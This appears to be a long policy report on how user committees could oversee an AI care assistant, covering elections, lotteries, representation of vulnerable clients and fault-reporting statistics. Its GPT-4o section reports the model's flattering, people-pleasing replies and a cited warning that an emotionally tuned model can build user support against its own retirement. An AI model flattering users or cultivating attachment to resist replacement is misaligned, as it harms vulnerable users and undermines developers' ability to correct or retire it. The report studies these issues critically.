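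Turnout was far higher than in any of the online votes. Where Schmidt gives separate figures for prisoners, between 53% and 75% voted. Most of them were voting for the first time. Many had no interest in national elections, but one man with eight years left to serve explained why this one was different: "I know these guys, I know what they're arguing for". The election was about the place where he lived, and he could find the winners on his wing if they broke their promises.

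Staff could vote too, and small differences in how voting was arranged had a large effect on their turnout. At Aylesbury in 2012, a ballot box stood by the front gate for a week and 61% of staff voted. At Maidstone, staff could vote only on election day, which excluded anyone who was off shift or could not leave their post, and 27% voted. Some Maidstone officers took the restriction as a sign that management did not want them to vote. Elsewhere in the study, officers obstructed the council's work because they felt they were losing power to prisoners.

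*Evaluation of the User Voice Prison and Community Councils* (Barry, Weaver and colleagues, 2016) compared prisons with councils to similar prisons without them. The trend in complaints was more favourable in the prisons with councils, and the evaluators estimate that these prisons would have had 480 more assaults on staff if they had followed the trend in the other prisons. Prisoners also won practical changes through the councils, such as telephones in cells and better distribution of clothing.

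These results should be discounted somewhat. User Voice commissioned the evaluation, and its staff helped choose interviewees and hand out questionnaires. A governor who pays for a council may also be a better governor in other ways, and Schmidt found that success depended largely on the prison's leadership. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the election from that of regular meetings with the governor. Schmidt also reports that when prisoners came to see a council as tokenistic, they felt more unfairly treated than before. An operator that holds an election and then ignores the elected representatives may therefore do worse than one that holds no election.

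Elections are harder to run among care clients, who live in their own homes and may never have met, than among prisoners, who share a building where campaigners can walk from door to door. User Voice also sets up councils for people on probation, who live in the community. According to Barry and colleagues, it holds no elections for those councils and relies on questionnaires and focus groups. Rapid turnover can also disrupt a council. At Camp Hill, one of the first prisons to try one, so many prisoners came and went that discussions lost continuity, and the same could happen on a hospital ward.

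The ballot design would still work well for the care association. Clients could vote for a list concerned with medicines, benefits or privacy, and nobody's name or diagnosis would have to appear on a leaflet. Some accountability would be lost, because voters could punish a list but not the particular member who had let them down. Whoever draws up the lists also decides much of what the committee will discuss, so the association should not draw them up.

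### Lotteries and surveys on AI behaviour

AI companies that want the public's views have mostly used samples of people instead of elections. The Meta forum of October 2023, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, is the best-documented example. The polling company YouGov recruited participants from panels of people who had already signed up to answer surveys, so the selection was not a pure lottery. YouGov then weighted the results to match each country's population.

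Chang and colleagues report how many people dropped out at each stage. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 attended. That is 9.4% of those interviewed, slightly below the turnout in EVE's first election. A weekend of discussion takes more effort than voting, but the comparison suggests that random selection doesn't solve the problem of who takes part.

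The participants' task was much more demanding than clicking on a candidate. They considered 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each, in small video groups with an automated moderator. Then they questioned experts who disagreed with one another. The share of Spanish participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 65.8% to 74.6%, and the American share rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. About four in ten participants had never used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. These non-users were generally more cautious than users, but the two groups' views drew closer over the weekend.

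The effect on the products is less clear. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, reports a recurring finding from Meta's forums on chatbots and AI agents, that people are open to many uses of chatbots provided they are properly informed, but gives no example of a change Meta made in response. Siu is the Stanford lab's associate director and an advocate of the method, but she argues that voluntary experiments are not enough.

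Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to help draft principles for a model. According to its Claude 3 model card (2024), Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to those it actually used. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behaviour, and OpenAI revised some passages where they did not. In each case the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. The Stanford lab also announced a forum on AI agents for autumn 2025 with companies including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal.

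All of these exercises end once the participants have given their advice about rules. If a chatbot later broke a rule they had recommended, they would have no way of finding out and no meeting at which to raise it.

That weakness comes from holding a one-off event, not from using a lottery. The care association could fill its nine seats by lot for two years. If its clients agreed at the same rate as YouGov's panels, it would have to approach about 95 of them to find nine who would serve. It would presumably have to approach more, since many clients are too ill for regular meetings. Those who agreed would again be partly self-selected.

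### What 220 votes would be worth

Suppose the association instead holds an election with the same turnout as EVE's first, so that 220 of its 2,000 clients vote. If the votes were spread as they were in EVE, the most popular candidate would get about 22 votes and the ninth member would win a seat with six, which a candidate could get from a small group of friends.

EVE now uses the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and any votes a candidate does not need go to those voters' next choices. With 220 voters and nine seats, any 23 people who rank the same candidate first can guarantee her election. This protects small groups with a shared problem, such as deaf clients. But it also allows 115 well-organised voters, fewer than 6% of all clients, to win five seats and control the committee.

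The 220 voters are not a reliable sample of client opinion either. If the association had picked 220 clients at random and all of them had answered, their views would probably lie within about six percentage points of the views of all 2,000. But these clients chose to vote, so they might be the ones with the strongest complaints or with a relative who fills in the form. Some clients cannot vote at all without help.

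With 220 votes, the committee could still reasonably ask for documents, collect complaints and demand reasons for a decision, because none of that takes anything away from the 1,780 clients who didn't vote. Low turnout is a weak reason for a manager to dismiss the committee, since no client voted for the manager either. But the vote would not justify the committee in claiming that most clients want the evening reminders to stop, or in trading one group's privacy for another group's safety. For that it would have to survey a random sample of clients, which would give it a kind of support that the election did not.

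A high turnout threshold would be the wrong way to fix this, at least if the operator controls what happens when the vote falls short. Facebook's 30% threshold would require 600 voters here, and its actual turnout in 2009 would mean six. The prison elections suggest that turnout well over half is possible, which would be more than 1,000 clients, but they took months of preparation by people the voters trusted. The association's home helpers could deliver ballot papers to clients' homes, but because they work for the association, someone else should collect and count the papers.

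## Whether a committee can represent the most vulnerable users

Any client of the care association may stand for one of the committee's nine seats, but some are much less likely to get one. The client with early dementia might forget the date of the meeting. The widow would have to campaign in the month when she is least able to. The man who keeps quiet about the assistant's mistakes to protect his home help would probably keep quiet on the committee too. Because whatever makes these clients vulnerable also makes them less likely to stand, vote, attend or speak up, a committee that treats all clients alike will tend to consist of those who need it least.

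A Montreal team faced this problem when it worked with patients to design MARVIN, a chatbot for people living with HIV. In *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration* (2025), Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues observe that the people with the most severe health problems, and those who care for them, may have the most useful views but little time to give them. Women were under-represented in MARVIN's early tests, although the team had recruited through clinics and community organisations. The team suspects that relying on clinic referrals and requiring a Facebook Messenger account both contributed.

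### What nine random seats would contain

Suppose the association fills the nine seats by lottery and everyone it draws accepts. If a group makes up 10% of clients, each draw has a 90% chance of picking someone outside the group, and the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The group therefore has about a 61% chance of getting at least one seat. For a group with share *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁹.

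| Share of clients | Number of clients | Chance of at least one seat | Chance of at least two seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 87% | 56% |
| 10% | 200 | 61% | 23% |
| 5% | 100 | 37% | 7% |
| 1% | 20 | 9% | 0.3% |

The odds are worse when a committee needs members from several groups. If five separate groups each make up 10% of clients, the chance that all five get a seat is only about 5%. Refusals also lower the odds. If members of a 10% group accept half as often as everyone else, the group's chance of a seat falls from 61% to 39%. A bigger committee would help, but it would need 29 seats to give a 10% group a 95% chance of at least one, and 59 seats for a 5% group.

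An election is no more reliable. If a group of 200 clients voted at the same rate as everyone else, the turnout assumed earlier would give it 22 voters. Even if they all backed the same person, they would be one short of the 23 who can guarantee a seat. In *Consumers or Citizens?* (2016), Brad Wright, who studies health policy, warns that the costs of taking part may exclude poorer people from Healthwatch, England's patient-voice body, which relies on volunteers. He cites evidence that elections are unlikely to solve this.

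### Reserved seats, pay and support

The association could reserve a seat for clients with dementia. If there are 200 of them, one seat in nine is roughly their share. A reserved seat for 20 deafblind clients would be about eleven times their share, which may be justified if nobody else would notice that the assistant is useless to them. But with only nine seats, the association cannot do the same for a tenth group. The number of seats also limits quotas within a lottery, though one member can count towards several quotas, for instance as a woman over 85 who lives alone.

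American community health centres treat mostly low-income patients. *III. Governance*, older guidance for these centres, asks those with extra funding for a special population, such as homeless people, to have at least one board member from that population. Its stated aim is to make boards sensitive to all patients' needs, and it denies imposing quotas.

Reserved seats suit lasting conditions better than temporary ones. A seat for people with dementia doesn't represent the widow, and a seat for the recently bereaved would need a new occupant every year. A reserved seat would also reveal its holder's circumstances to the neighbours. The association could avoid this by publishing which kinds of experience the committee includes without saying which member has which.

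A committee seat is of little use to someone who cannot follow the meeting. Jaiswal and colleagues recommend fair pay for patients who help design or oversee a chatbot. For MARVIN they also list introductory material before each session, documents in two languages, the option of joining by video, captions, and smaller working groups. Patients on the design committee could vote on changes to the chatbot. These lessons come from the team's own experience on one project, and they did not test whether sessions would have gone worse without such help. Still, most measures are cheap. Paying nine clients for four hours each a month means 36 paid hours, although the association would first have to check that the money does not reduce anyone's benefits.

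A client with dementia might need short papers, one question at a time, and a supporter who helps her follow the discussion but has no vote. The European Working Group of People with Dementia, which Alzheimer Europe set up in 2012, works roughly like this. All its members have dementia, national Alzheimer associations nominate them, and they can bring a supporter. The group is good evidence that a dementia diagnosis does not rule someone out of serving on a committee. But people who can travel to an international meeting are probably not typical of people with dementia, and some clients will be too ill to attend any meeting. A committee member could visit a few of these clients at home before each meeting, with their agreement, and watch how they use the assistant.

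### Relatives and other proxies

When a client can't take part even with support, somebody else has to speak for her. Hoffmann's (2026) presentation on recruiting board members explains that in American health centres, a patient's parent or legal guardian can count as a patient member. This is an obvious solution for small children, but less so for an 84-year-old woman whose daughter visits on Sundays.

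A relative who represents a vulnerable user may guess wrong about what that user wants. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which relatives and other surrogates predicted which treatments a patient would want, and found that they were right 68% of the time. Families have probably discussed preferences about an AI assistant even less than preferences about resuscitation, though the stakes are lower.

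Her interests may also differ from her mother's. She might want the assistant to tell her whenever her mother skips a meal or sounds confused, while her mother would rather keep that private. She might like a companion that keeps her mother talking for three hours a day because it makes her feel less guilty about not visiting. If she helps pay for the care, she has a reason to prefer the assistant to a more expensive home helper. None of this makes her a bad daughter, and the two women want many of the same things, such as correct reminders for her mother to take her tablets.

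HRSA's *Board Composition* sets out the US agency's requirements for the boards of the health centres it funds. Its conflict-of-interest rules are stricter about staff than about patients' families. HRSA bars a centre's employees and their immediate relatives from the board, and does not allow an outside organisation to select the chair or a majority of the members. The care association could adopt both rules, but they would not address the conflict between mother and daughter. For that, the association could require a proxy to say whether she is reporting what her mother said, what her mother used to prefer, or what she herself thinks best. She could also abstain when the committee decides what relatives may see.

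### Patient majorities in American health centres

The health centres provide the best evidence on what happens when patients formally hold power. HRSA requires a board of 9 to 25 members to govern each centre, and at least 51% of the members must be the centre's patients. As a group, these patient members must reflect the centre's patients in characteristics such as race, ethnicity and sex.

In *Who governs federally qualified health centers?*, Wright divided board members into people who were not patients, patients who did not resemble the typical patient, and patients who did. The last group was only a minority of board members. Interviews with 30 board members confirmed significant socioeconomic gaps between patient members and the mostly low-income people the centres treat. A board can match its patients in race, ethnicity and sex and still consist largely of better-off patients.

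Patients who resemble the other board members also tend to miss out on leading positions. In *Do patients have a voice?*, Wright (2013) used four years of board data and found that they were significantly less likely to chair the board or sit on its executive committee. This fits the sociological theory of status generalisation, according to which small groups reproduce the ranking of the society around them. For example, people listen more to a retired lawyer than to a cleaner, even on subjects the cleaner knows more about. Boards also largely perpetuate themselves, since sitting members help decide who joins.

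There is little evidence that patients on a health centre's board change its services. *Consumer governance and the provision of enabling services* (2012) used data from 2002 to 2007 to examine non-clinical services that help people get to care. The share of board members who were patients made no difference to how much of this help a centre provided, although patients on the executive committee had a small influence on which services it offered. *When patients govern*, by Wright and Ricketts, examined care for which centres receive no payment. The share of uninsured patients explained how much of this care a centre gave, and patient governance did not, again apart from a small effect of the executive committee.

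These results are discouraging, but they do not show that patient boards are useless. Since the law requires a patient majority, the studies mostly compare small majorities with large ones, and cannot show how a centre would behave with no patients on its board. The small but recurring executive committee effect suggests that it matters who sets the agenda. Wright and Martin's *Mission, Margin, and the Role of Consumer Governance in Decision-Making* supports this. Their interviewees valued patient members for knowing what the community needed and how good the services were, but criticised them as unskilled and not objective. Directors and staff seemed to have more influence than the board.

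This is a reason for the care association to think about the chair as carefully as about the seats. If the nine members elect a chair, they will probably pick the most confident person. They could rotate the position instead, or let each member put one item on the agenda before the chair adds any.

### Resident councils in nursing homes

Nursing homes are a closer match for frail clients. US federal rules give their residents the right to form a group and require the home to provide a private place for it to meet. Staff may attend only if the residents invite them. The home must act promptly on the group's grievances and recommendations and be able to show how it responded and why, though it need not do everything the group asks. A committee for an AI assistant could copy most of these rules. The rule about staff would be particularly useful to the man who worries about his home help.

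A right to meet helps residents who can follow a meeting. According to official estimates, nearly half of American nursing home residents have dementia. Those without it are presumably the ones who attend an hour-long discussion, and they can speak with most confidence about things they all experience, such as food, noise and laundry.

A narrow subject may make it easier for vulnerable users to contribute. *The Taste Buddies* (Baur and Abma, 2012) describes residents of a Dutch care home who formed a group to improve the meals. Someone who could not discuss the home's catering policy can still say that the soup is cold. Similarly, a client with dementia may be unable to comment on the assistant's standing instructions, but a committee member could play her two versions of the evening reminder and ask which she likes better. She would still have no vote, but the committee would hear her own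 preference, which neither her daughter nor a questionnaire could supply.

### Tokenism and experienced insiders

Sherry Arnstein's article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) gave the usual account of tokenism. She ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens gain. She used "tokenism" for the middle of the scale, where officials inform people, consult them or give a few of them seats, but keep the right to decide. By that standard, any user committee with only advisory power risks tokenism, however well it represents users.

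In *Patient family advisors’ perspectives on engagement in health‐care quality improvement initiatives*, patients and relatives who had joined hospital improvement teams believed that the health system generally treats people like them as "guests". One of them said, "We don't belong to the groups…we are not part of the system." Small numbers are part of the problem, and *Consumer input into health care* questions whether one or two representatives on a committee can accurately reflect other patients. A committee of nine clients avoids that isolation among its members, but a single member with dementia could still be treated as a guest by the other eight.

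A different risk is that long-serving lay members come to see things as the professionals do. Wright's commentary on Healthwatch describes the underlying paradox that organisers look for ordinary patients with an extraordinary ability to represent others. Researchers disagree about whether such people can play a meaningful role without established interests co-opting them. Jonathan Ives and colleagues argued in *PPI, paradoxes and Plato* (2013) that training lay members for the work can make them lose the lay perspective that organisers wanted from them. Kristina Staley replied the same year that there is no paradox, because people keep their experience of illness whatever else they learn.

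Lay members' apparent drift toward the way experts talk is probably due in part to how committees select them. *Developing a national strategy of consumer and community involvement* describes an Australian women's health research network that paid its lay advisers and placed them on all its executive committees. It chose them for qualities that included earlier committee work, a high level of knowledge of the health system and links to diverse communities. These criteria are a sensible way to find people who can work confidently with academics, but they also favor people who already talk like academics. To show that members change with time, a study would have to follow the same people from their first meeting to their last.

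Fixed terms are the obvious precaution. If the association's members served staggered two-year terms, renewable once, about half the committee would always have some experience. But members would have to leave at about the time they had learned to question the developer's engineers.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Even if the committee reached vulnerable users and listened to them, some of what they want might be bad for them or for others like them. The clearest case is the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

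The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as complacent and people-pleasing. OpenAI withdrew one especially flattering update in April 2025. Many users liked the model's manner, and when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, they protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth, but that newer models now reflected this feedback and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

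That percentage understates the demand because, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out, only paying subscribers could choose a model. It can also represent many people. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, cite an estimate of 800,000 affected users, or 0.1% of 800 million.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Users also objected to having no choice, and one compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Posts that used words such as "forced" were more than three times as likely as most others to demand rights, though only 31 posts were in that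 group.

Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% a request for access to the model, and only about 1% a request for compensation or a similar remedy. These percentages are provisional because a language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu had so far checked its work only on the reasons, in a sample of 200.

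Both studies show what campaigners said, but the campaigners were a small and vocal group. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each and were equivalent to less than 1% of the estimated 800,000 users affected.

### Attached users and harmed users

Users whom GPT-4o had harmed were in no position to run their own campaign. Several of the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health concern this model, and relatives brought some of them because the user had died. The courts have not yet decided what the model contributed. Other users may have been attached to the model without knowing that it was harming them. Gilbert, whose anxiety ChatGPT had fed with weeks of reassurance, would have looked like a satisfied user until the day he wrote to his therapist.

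A committee chosen by lottery would almost certainly have contained none of the attached users. With nine seats, a group that makes up 0.1% of users has about a 0.9% chance of having a member drawn. If all 800,000 had voted in an election, and everyone else had turned out at the 0.32% rate of Facebook's first vote, the attached users would have cast about 24% of the votes, enough for two of nine seats under the single transferable vote. This is an extreme assumption, but they would still have won one seat if only half of them had voted. The relatives of people who had died would have had no vote unless the rules gave them one. So an elected committee would probably have represented attached users, but it would have represented harmed users only if it had reserved seats for them or their families.

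One view is that a committee should be wary of speaking for users who are attached to a model, because their wishes are a symptom of that attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, draws on research about companion AI to suggest that the campaign against retiring an older model expressed grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the newer models could do. It also relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, the model under review helps create the support for keeping it.

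Bye and Kuhlmann object to this way of treating users. They accept that emotionally engaging systems can exploit people, and that children and people in crisis face real harm. But they argue that institutions presume users who are attached to an AI are confused, and then treat any protest as further evidence of confusion. Many of these users know they are talking to a machine. Bye and Kuhlmann add that some would otherwise have nobody to talk to. Overriding such people for their own good is paternalistic, and it would be odd to call a committee that did so their representative.

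The charge of paternalism is strong when the risk falls on the person choosing. An adult who finds GPT-4o comforting, and knows that it flatters, has a good claim to keep using it. The charge is weaker against a decision about what to offer everyone, because the model also reaches people who do not know about the flattery or cannot resist it, and the campaigners had no mandate from them. OpenAI also wanted to concentrate on the models most people use, so its reasons were not purely protective.

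A committee could have treated the campaigners' posts as good evidence of what they stood to lose, but not as evidence that the model was safe for others. To decide whether to keep the model, the committee would have needed figures on harm, which elections and hashtags can't provide. It could have objected to how OpenAI removed the model without those figures. In August 2025 users lost GPT-4o on the day its successor arrived, and in 2026 they had about two weeks' notice. Attached users would have wanted a longer and better explained transition, and the families of people who had come to rely on the model in a crisis probably would have too.

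The care association could face the same situation on a small scale. If the developer retires the model behind the assistant, some clients who talk to it every evening will notice that it has changed. The committee could ask for two months' notice, for a home helper to tell those clients in person, and for a few more weeks of access to the old version. One person Lai quotes, who had called the model Hugh, most regretted not having had the chance to say goodbye.

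## How a committee could find out what an assistant does wrong

Before a committee can object to an assistant's behaviour, it needs evidence of what the assistant does. It could collect reports from users and relatives, have somebody read a sample of conversations, or test the assistant. Researchers have studied parts of this work, but no user committee appears to have combined them to review an assistant already in use. The following procedure is therefore a proposal.

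### From a telephone call to a finding

Suppose the wife of the care association's client with early dementia rings the committee. On Tuesday the assistant told her husband to take his blood pressure tablet in the evening, and on Wednesday it told him to take it in the morning. He remembers neither conversation, but she was in the room for both.

The person who takes the call should not work for the association, because some clients fear that a complaint will cost them their home help. The form should be short. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting faults in AI systems. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three channels let reporters stay anonymous. People who report faults want few questions, while those who receive the reports want enough detail to act on. Longpre and colleagues designed a form with six required fields, which shows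 further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. They consulted 49 experts, mostly from AI companies, universities and security organisations, so it is unclear how well the form would suit this caller.

Clients cannot supply much of what a developer needs to know. The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), for example, includes the model's name and version and how the operator set it up. The association's software could attach these details automatically, along with the documents and memory notes the assistant was using. The caller would only have to say what happened and when, whether anyone was harmed, and whether somebody may look at the conversations.

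The person taking the call then sorts the report by urgency. A possible double dose goes straight to the association's duty nurse, while a complaint about a patronising reminder can wait for the committee's monthly meeting. The committee would write the sorting rules in advance and check afterwards how long urgent reports took to reach someone.

At the meeting, members choose a few cases to examine, perhaps three in two hours. Severity matters most, but a minor fault that affects 500 clients may deserve attention before a serious one that the association has already fixed. Members should also leave time for a fault that nobody has reported, such as one found in a test.

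For the tablets case, the committee needs records, including the two conversations, the reminder schedule and the assistant's notes about the client. It might learn even more if the association counted the clients to whom the assistant gave two different times for the same tablet within a week. The association could share that number without handing over the clients' conversations.

The association then gives its side. The doctor may have changed the prescription on Tuesday night, in which case both answers were correct. Or the assistant's memory may still have held the old time after a nurse entered the new one. The wife should hear the explanation and be able to answer it, since she may know that no doctor rang that week. If the association can't explain what happened, the committee also needs to question the developer.

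The committee's finding should state separately what happened, why it happened and how common it is, because the committee may be sure of one and not the others. For example, it might be certain that the assistant gave conflicting times, think an outdated note was probably the cause, and find that 14 other clients had the same problem.

The committee tells the caller the result first, then publishes a summary without personal details. It might delay publication if someone could exploit the fault before the association fixes it. It should also publish how many reports it received and how many were mistaken. Otherwise the association could fairly complain that the committee publicises only the assistant's failures.

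### Reading conversations or waiting for reports

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, or about ten of the association's 10,000 a week. If reviewers read 200 conversations picked at random, they have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one harmful one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,000. At three minutes each, that would take 150 hours, and the nine members together have only 36 paid hours a month.

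Finding no harm in the 200 conversations would not be very reassuring either, because the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 150 harmful conversations a week.

Reports make better use of the members' time. If users or relatives report 5% of harmful conversations, the committee has a 40% chance of receiving at least one report in the first week and a 95% chance within six weeks. The 5% is an assumption, and the wait for a first report depends heavily on it.

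| Share of harmful conversations that someone reports | Expected reports in a year | Wait for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104 | under 2 weeks |
| 5% | 26 | 6 weeks |
| 1% | 5 | 30 weeks |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | nearly 6 years |

Reports cannot show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people noticed it and didn't report it. Reports could double because the association publicised the committee's telephone number, even if the assistant had not got worse. Readers can estimate the rate from a large enough random sample of conversations, provided they recognise harm when they see it. They would often need more than the transcript to do this. Without seeing the prescription, for example, a reader could not tell that "Take it in the morning" was wrong.

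The committee could use reports to decide what to read. After the call about the tablets, reviewers might read only conversations about medicines. If one in 100 of those is harmful, reading 200 would give reviewers an 87% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation. The sample would no longer represent all the association's conversations, but reading it would be a better use of ten hours.

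### Harms that users do not recognise

Neither calculation accounts for people reporting some harms much more readily than others. Clients might report half of all rude replies but none of the flattering ones that make an anxiety worse.

Relatives' accounts of harm differ from users' own. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm to mental health collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. Users sent 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others sent 90. About 60% of the second-hand reports described a loss of insight (roughly, the person could not see that they were unwell), compared with 22% of users' own reports. For social isolation, the figures were about 84% and 31%. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide, which the user could not have reported.

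The contrast probably overstates how much users fail to notice. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had become isolated, and Morrin and colleagues point out that second-hand reports may concern more severe or conspicuous cases. The accounts cannot show how common such harm is, because nobody verified them and they came only from people who chose to report harm. They are still a good reason to give relatives and home helpers their own way to report. Harm to a client who lives alone and rarely has visitors could still go unreported.

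Public collections of incidents are even more skewed towards dramatic cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. It found that reporting favours acute events that could lead to legal action or media coverage over harms that build slowly, stay private or come to seem normal. In a case study on chatbots and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found mostly cases of actual self-harm, the resulting lawsuits, and composite accounts of how chatbots tend to respond. A committee that relied on these collections would learn about a slow harm only after it had led to a serious incident.

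Reviewers can find some of these slow harms by reading the same clients' conversations over time. For the effort of reading 200 random conversations, which would come from nearly 200 people, they could read everything that ten clients said to the assistant in a month. They might then see one client asking for reassurance more and more often, even though each reply looks harmless by itself. But ten clients are too few to find a rare problem, and reading a month of someone's conversations intrudes on their privacy much more than reading a single conversation.

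### Why neighbours should perhaps not read transcripts

The committee's members are clients of the same association, so one of them may know the client's sister or be the neighbour he has complained about to the assistant.

Redaction, meaning the removal of names and other identifying details, gives limited protection in such a small community. Suppose a transcript reveals three unrelated facts about a client, each true of one client in ten. On average, only two of the 2,000 clients will fit all three. Reviewers could remove those facts too, but they may be what made the reply harmful, for example if the client had just lost her husband or had a weak heart.

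The Human Line Project removed direct and indirect identifiers before passing its reports to the researchers, who received no contact details and have not published the original texts. This is sensible for a study, but a committee would sometimes need to ask the wife another question about the tablets. A trusted person outside the committee could keep her contact details and pass on its questions.

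Consent should come in separate steps. The wife might let a nurse read the two conversations without wanting the committee to see them, or let the committee discuss them but not publish an extract. Her husband should decide for himself if he can. If he can't, leaving the decision to her is awkward, because he may have been talking to the assistant about her. If clients only tick a box when they first receive the assistant, that would be weak consent to later reading, especially if they depend on the association for their care. A client also can't consent for the daughter or home helper he has described.

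Clients could also donate conversations they think the committee should see. This gives them more control, but they are unlikely to donate ones that embarrass them or in which they noticed nothing wrong. Donated conversations can therefore show that a fault exists but not how common it is. A random sample drawn only from clients who agree to take part has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

It may be better for members not to read transcripts themselves. The committee could appoint two readers from another town, bind them to confidentiality and tell them what to look for. They would report counts and retell worrying exchanges with invented details. An outside reader might have seen nothing wrong with Tessa's diet advice, so the readers should also retell exchanges they are unsure about and let members judge them. Clients would still have to know that someone may read their conversations,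 which could make the man who fears for his home help even more guarded.

### How aggregated individual reporting works

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a reporting system for finding faults that show up only across many reports. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the AI behaves, and certain results lead to action. According to the paper, no public reporting system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

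The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outsider. A developer can fix what it finds but can also keep the findings to itself. An outsider can go to the press or the courts, but it has less information and often no lasting funding. A user committee could do the job if the association gave it the facts that an outsider lacks, such as when the model changed.

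The paper contrasts two American reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. According to the paper, the bureau's complaint database is not known to have led to further enforcement or legislation. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) monitors whether particular side effects appear unusually often.

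Complaints on social media sometimes expose an assistant's faults without a committee. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 after about a week of online complaints. The fault affected many kinds of users and produced examples that people enjoyed sharing. Accounts of long-running delusions involving ChatGPT appeared on Reddit at around the same time, but they led to no comparable public action. The paper suggests that this was partly because the delusions were harder to fix, and partly because individual stories are less convincing evidence of a pattern.

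### Testing whether one group suffers more harm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for deciding when a group appears in the reports often enough to justify an alarm. The method tests whether the group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of all users, where β is a number the committee chooses. If 10% of the association's clients have dementia and β is 2, the committee tests whether more than 20% of the reports concern clients with dementia.

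The committee will want to check for problems after every report, but checking that often makes an ordinary significance test unreliable, because a striking run of reports will eventually arise by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the risk of a false alarm however often the committee checks.

The version that performed best overall works like a series of bets against the assumption that the group's share is 20% or less. In a simplified form with a fixed stake, the committee starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each report about a client with dementia multiplies the money by 1.8, and every other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the true share is 20%, the money stays the same on average (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1), so a large gain is evidence that the true share is higher.

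The committee divides the number of groups it is testing by the risk of a false alarm it will accept, and raises the alarm when the money reaches that threshold. With five groups and a 10% risk, the threshold is 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50. If 11 of the first 22 reports concerned clients with dementia, the money would have grown to about 55. The full method adjusts the stake as reports come in, so it can detect a real excess sooner.

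An alarm shows only that the group is over-represented in the reports. It may suffer more harm, or it may just report more readily. Dai and colleagues handle this by assuming a limit on how much more readily the group reports. If its ratio of reports to harmful events is at most *b* times the average ratio, its risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. With β at 2 and *b* at 1.25, clients with dementia would face at least 1.6 times the average risk. But if attentive relatives make the clients' ratio twice the average, the same alarm is compatible with an average risk.

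A second formula estimates how many members of the group have been harmed, but it requires assumptions about the rates of both true and false reports. Suppose harmed members report at twice the population's average rate and unharmed members report at the average rate. If the group's share of reports is then 1.5 times its share of the population, half of its members have been harmed. Small changes in these assumptions could greatly change the estimate, and a committee cannot tell from the reports alone whether the assumptions are right.

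For vulnerable users, under-reporting is the more worrying bias. If clients with dementia suffered harm three times as often as average but each harm was only a third as likely to be reported, their share of the reports would match their share of clients, and the test would detect nothing unusual. A committee should never treat the absence of an alarm as proof that such a group is safe.

### What the method found in two case studies

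The first case study used real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and covered 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting method would have identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Dai and colleagues suggest that the method might have found the pattern sooner than the studies that established it. However, they knew which side effect to look for, and a committee may not know in advance whether to watch for medicine errors or bad pension advice.

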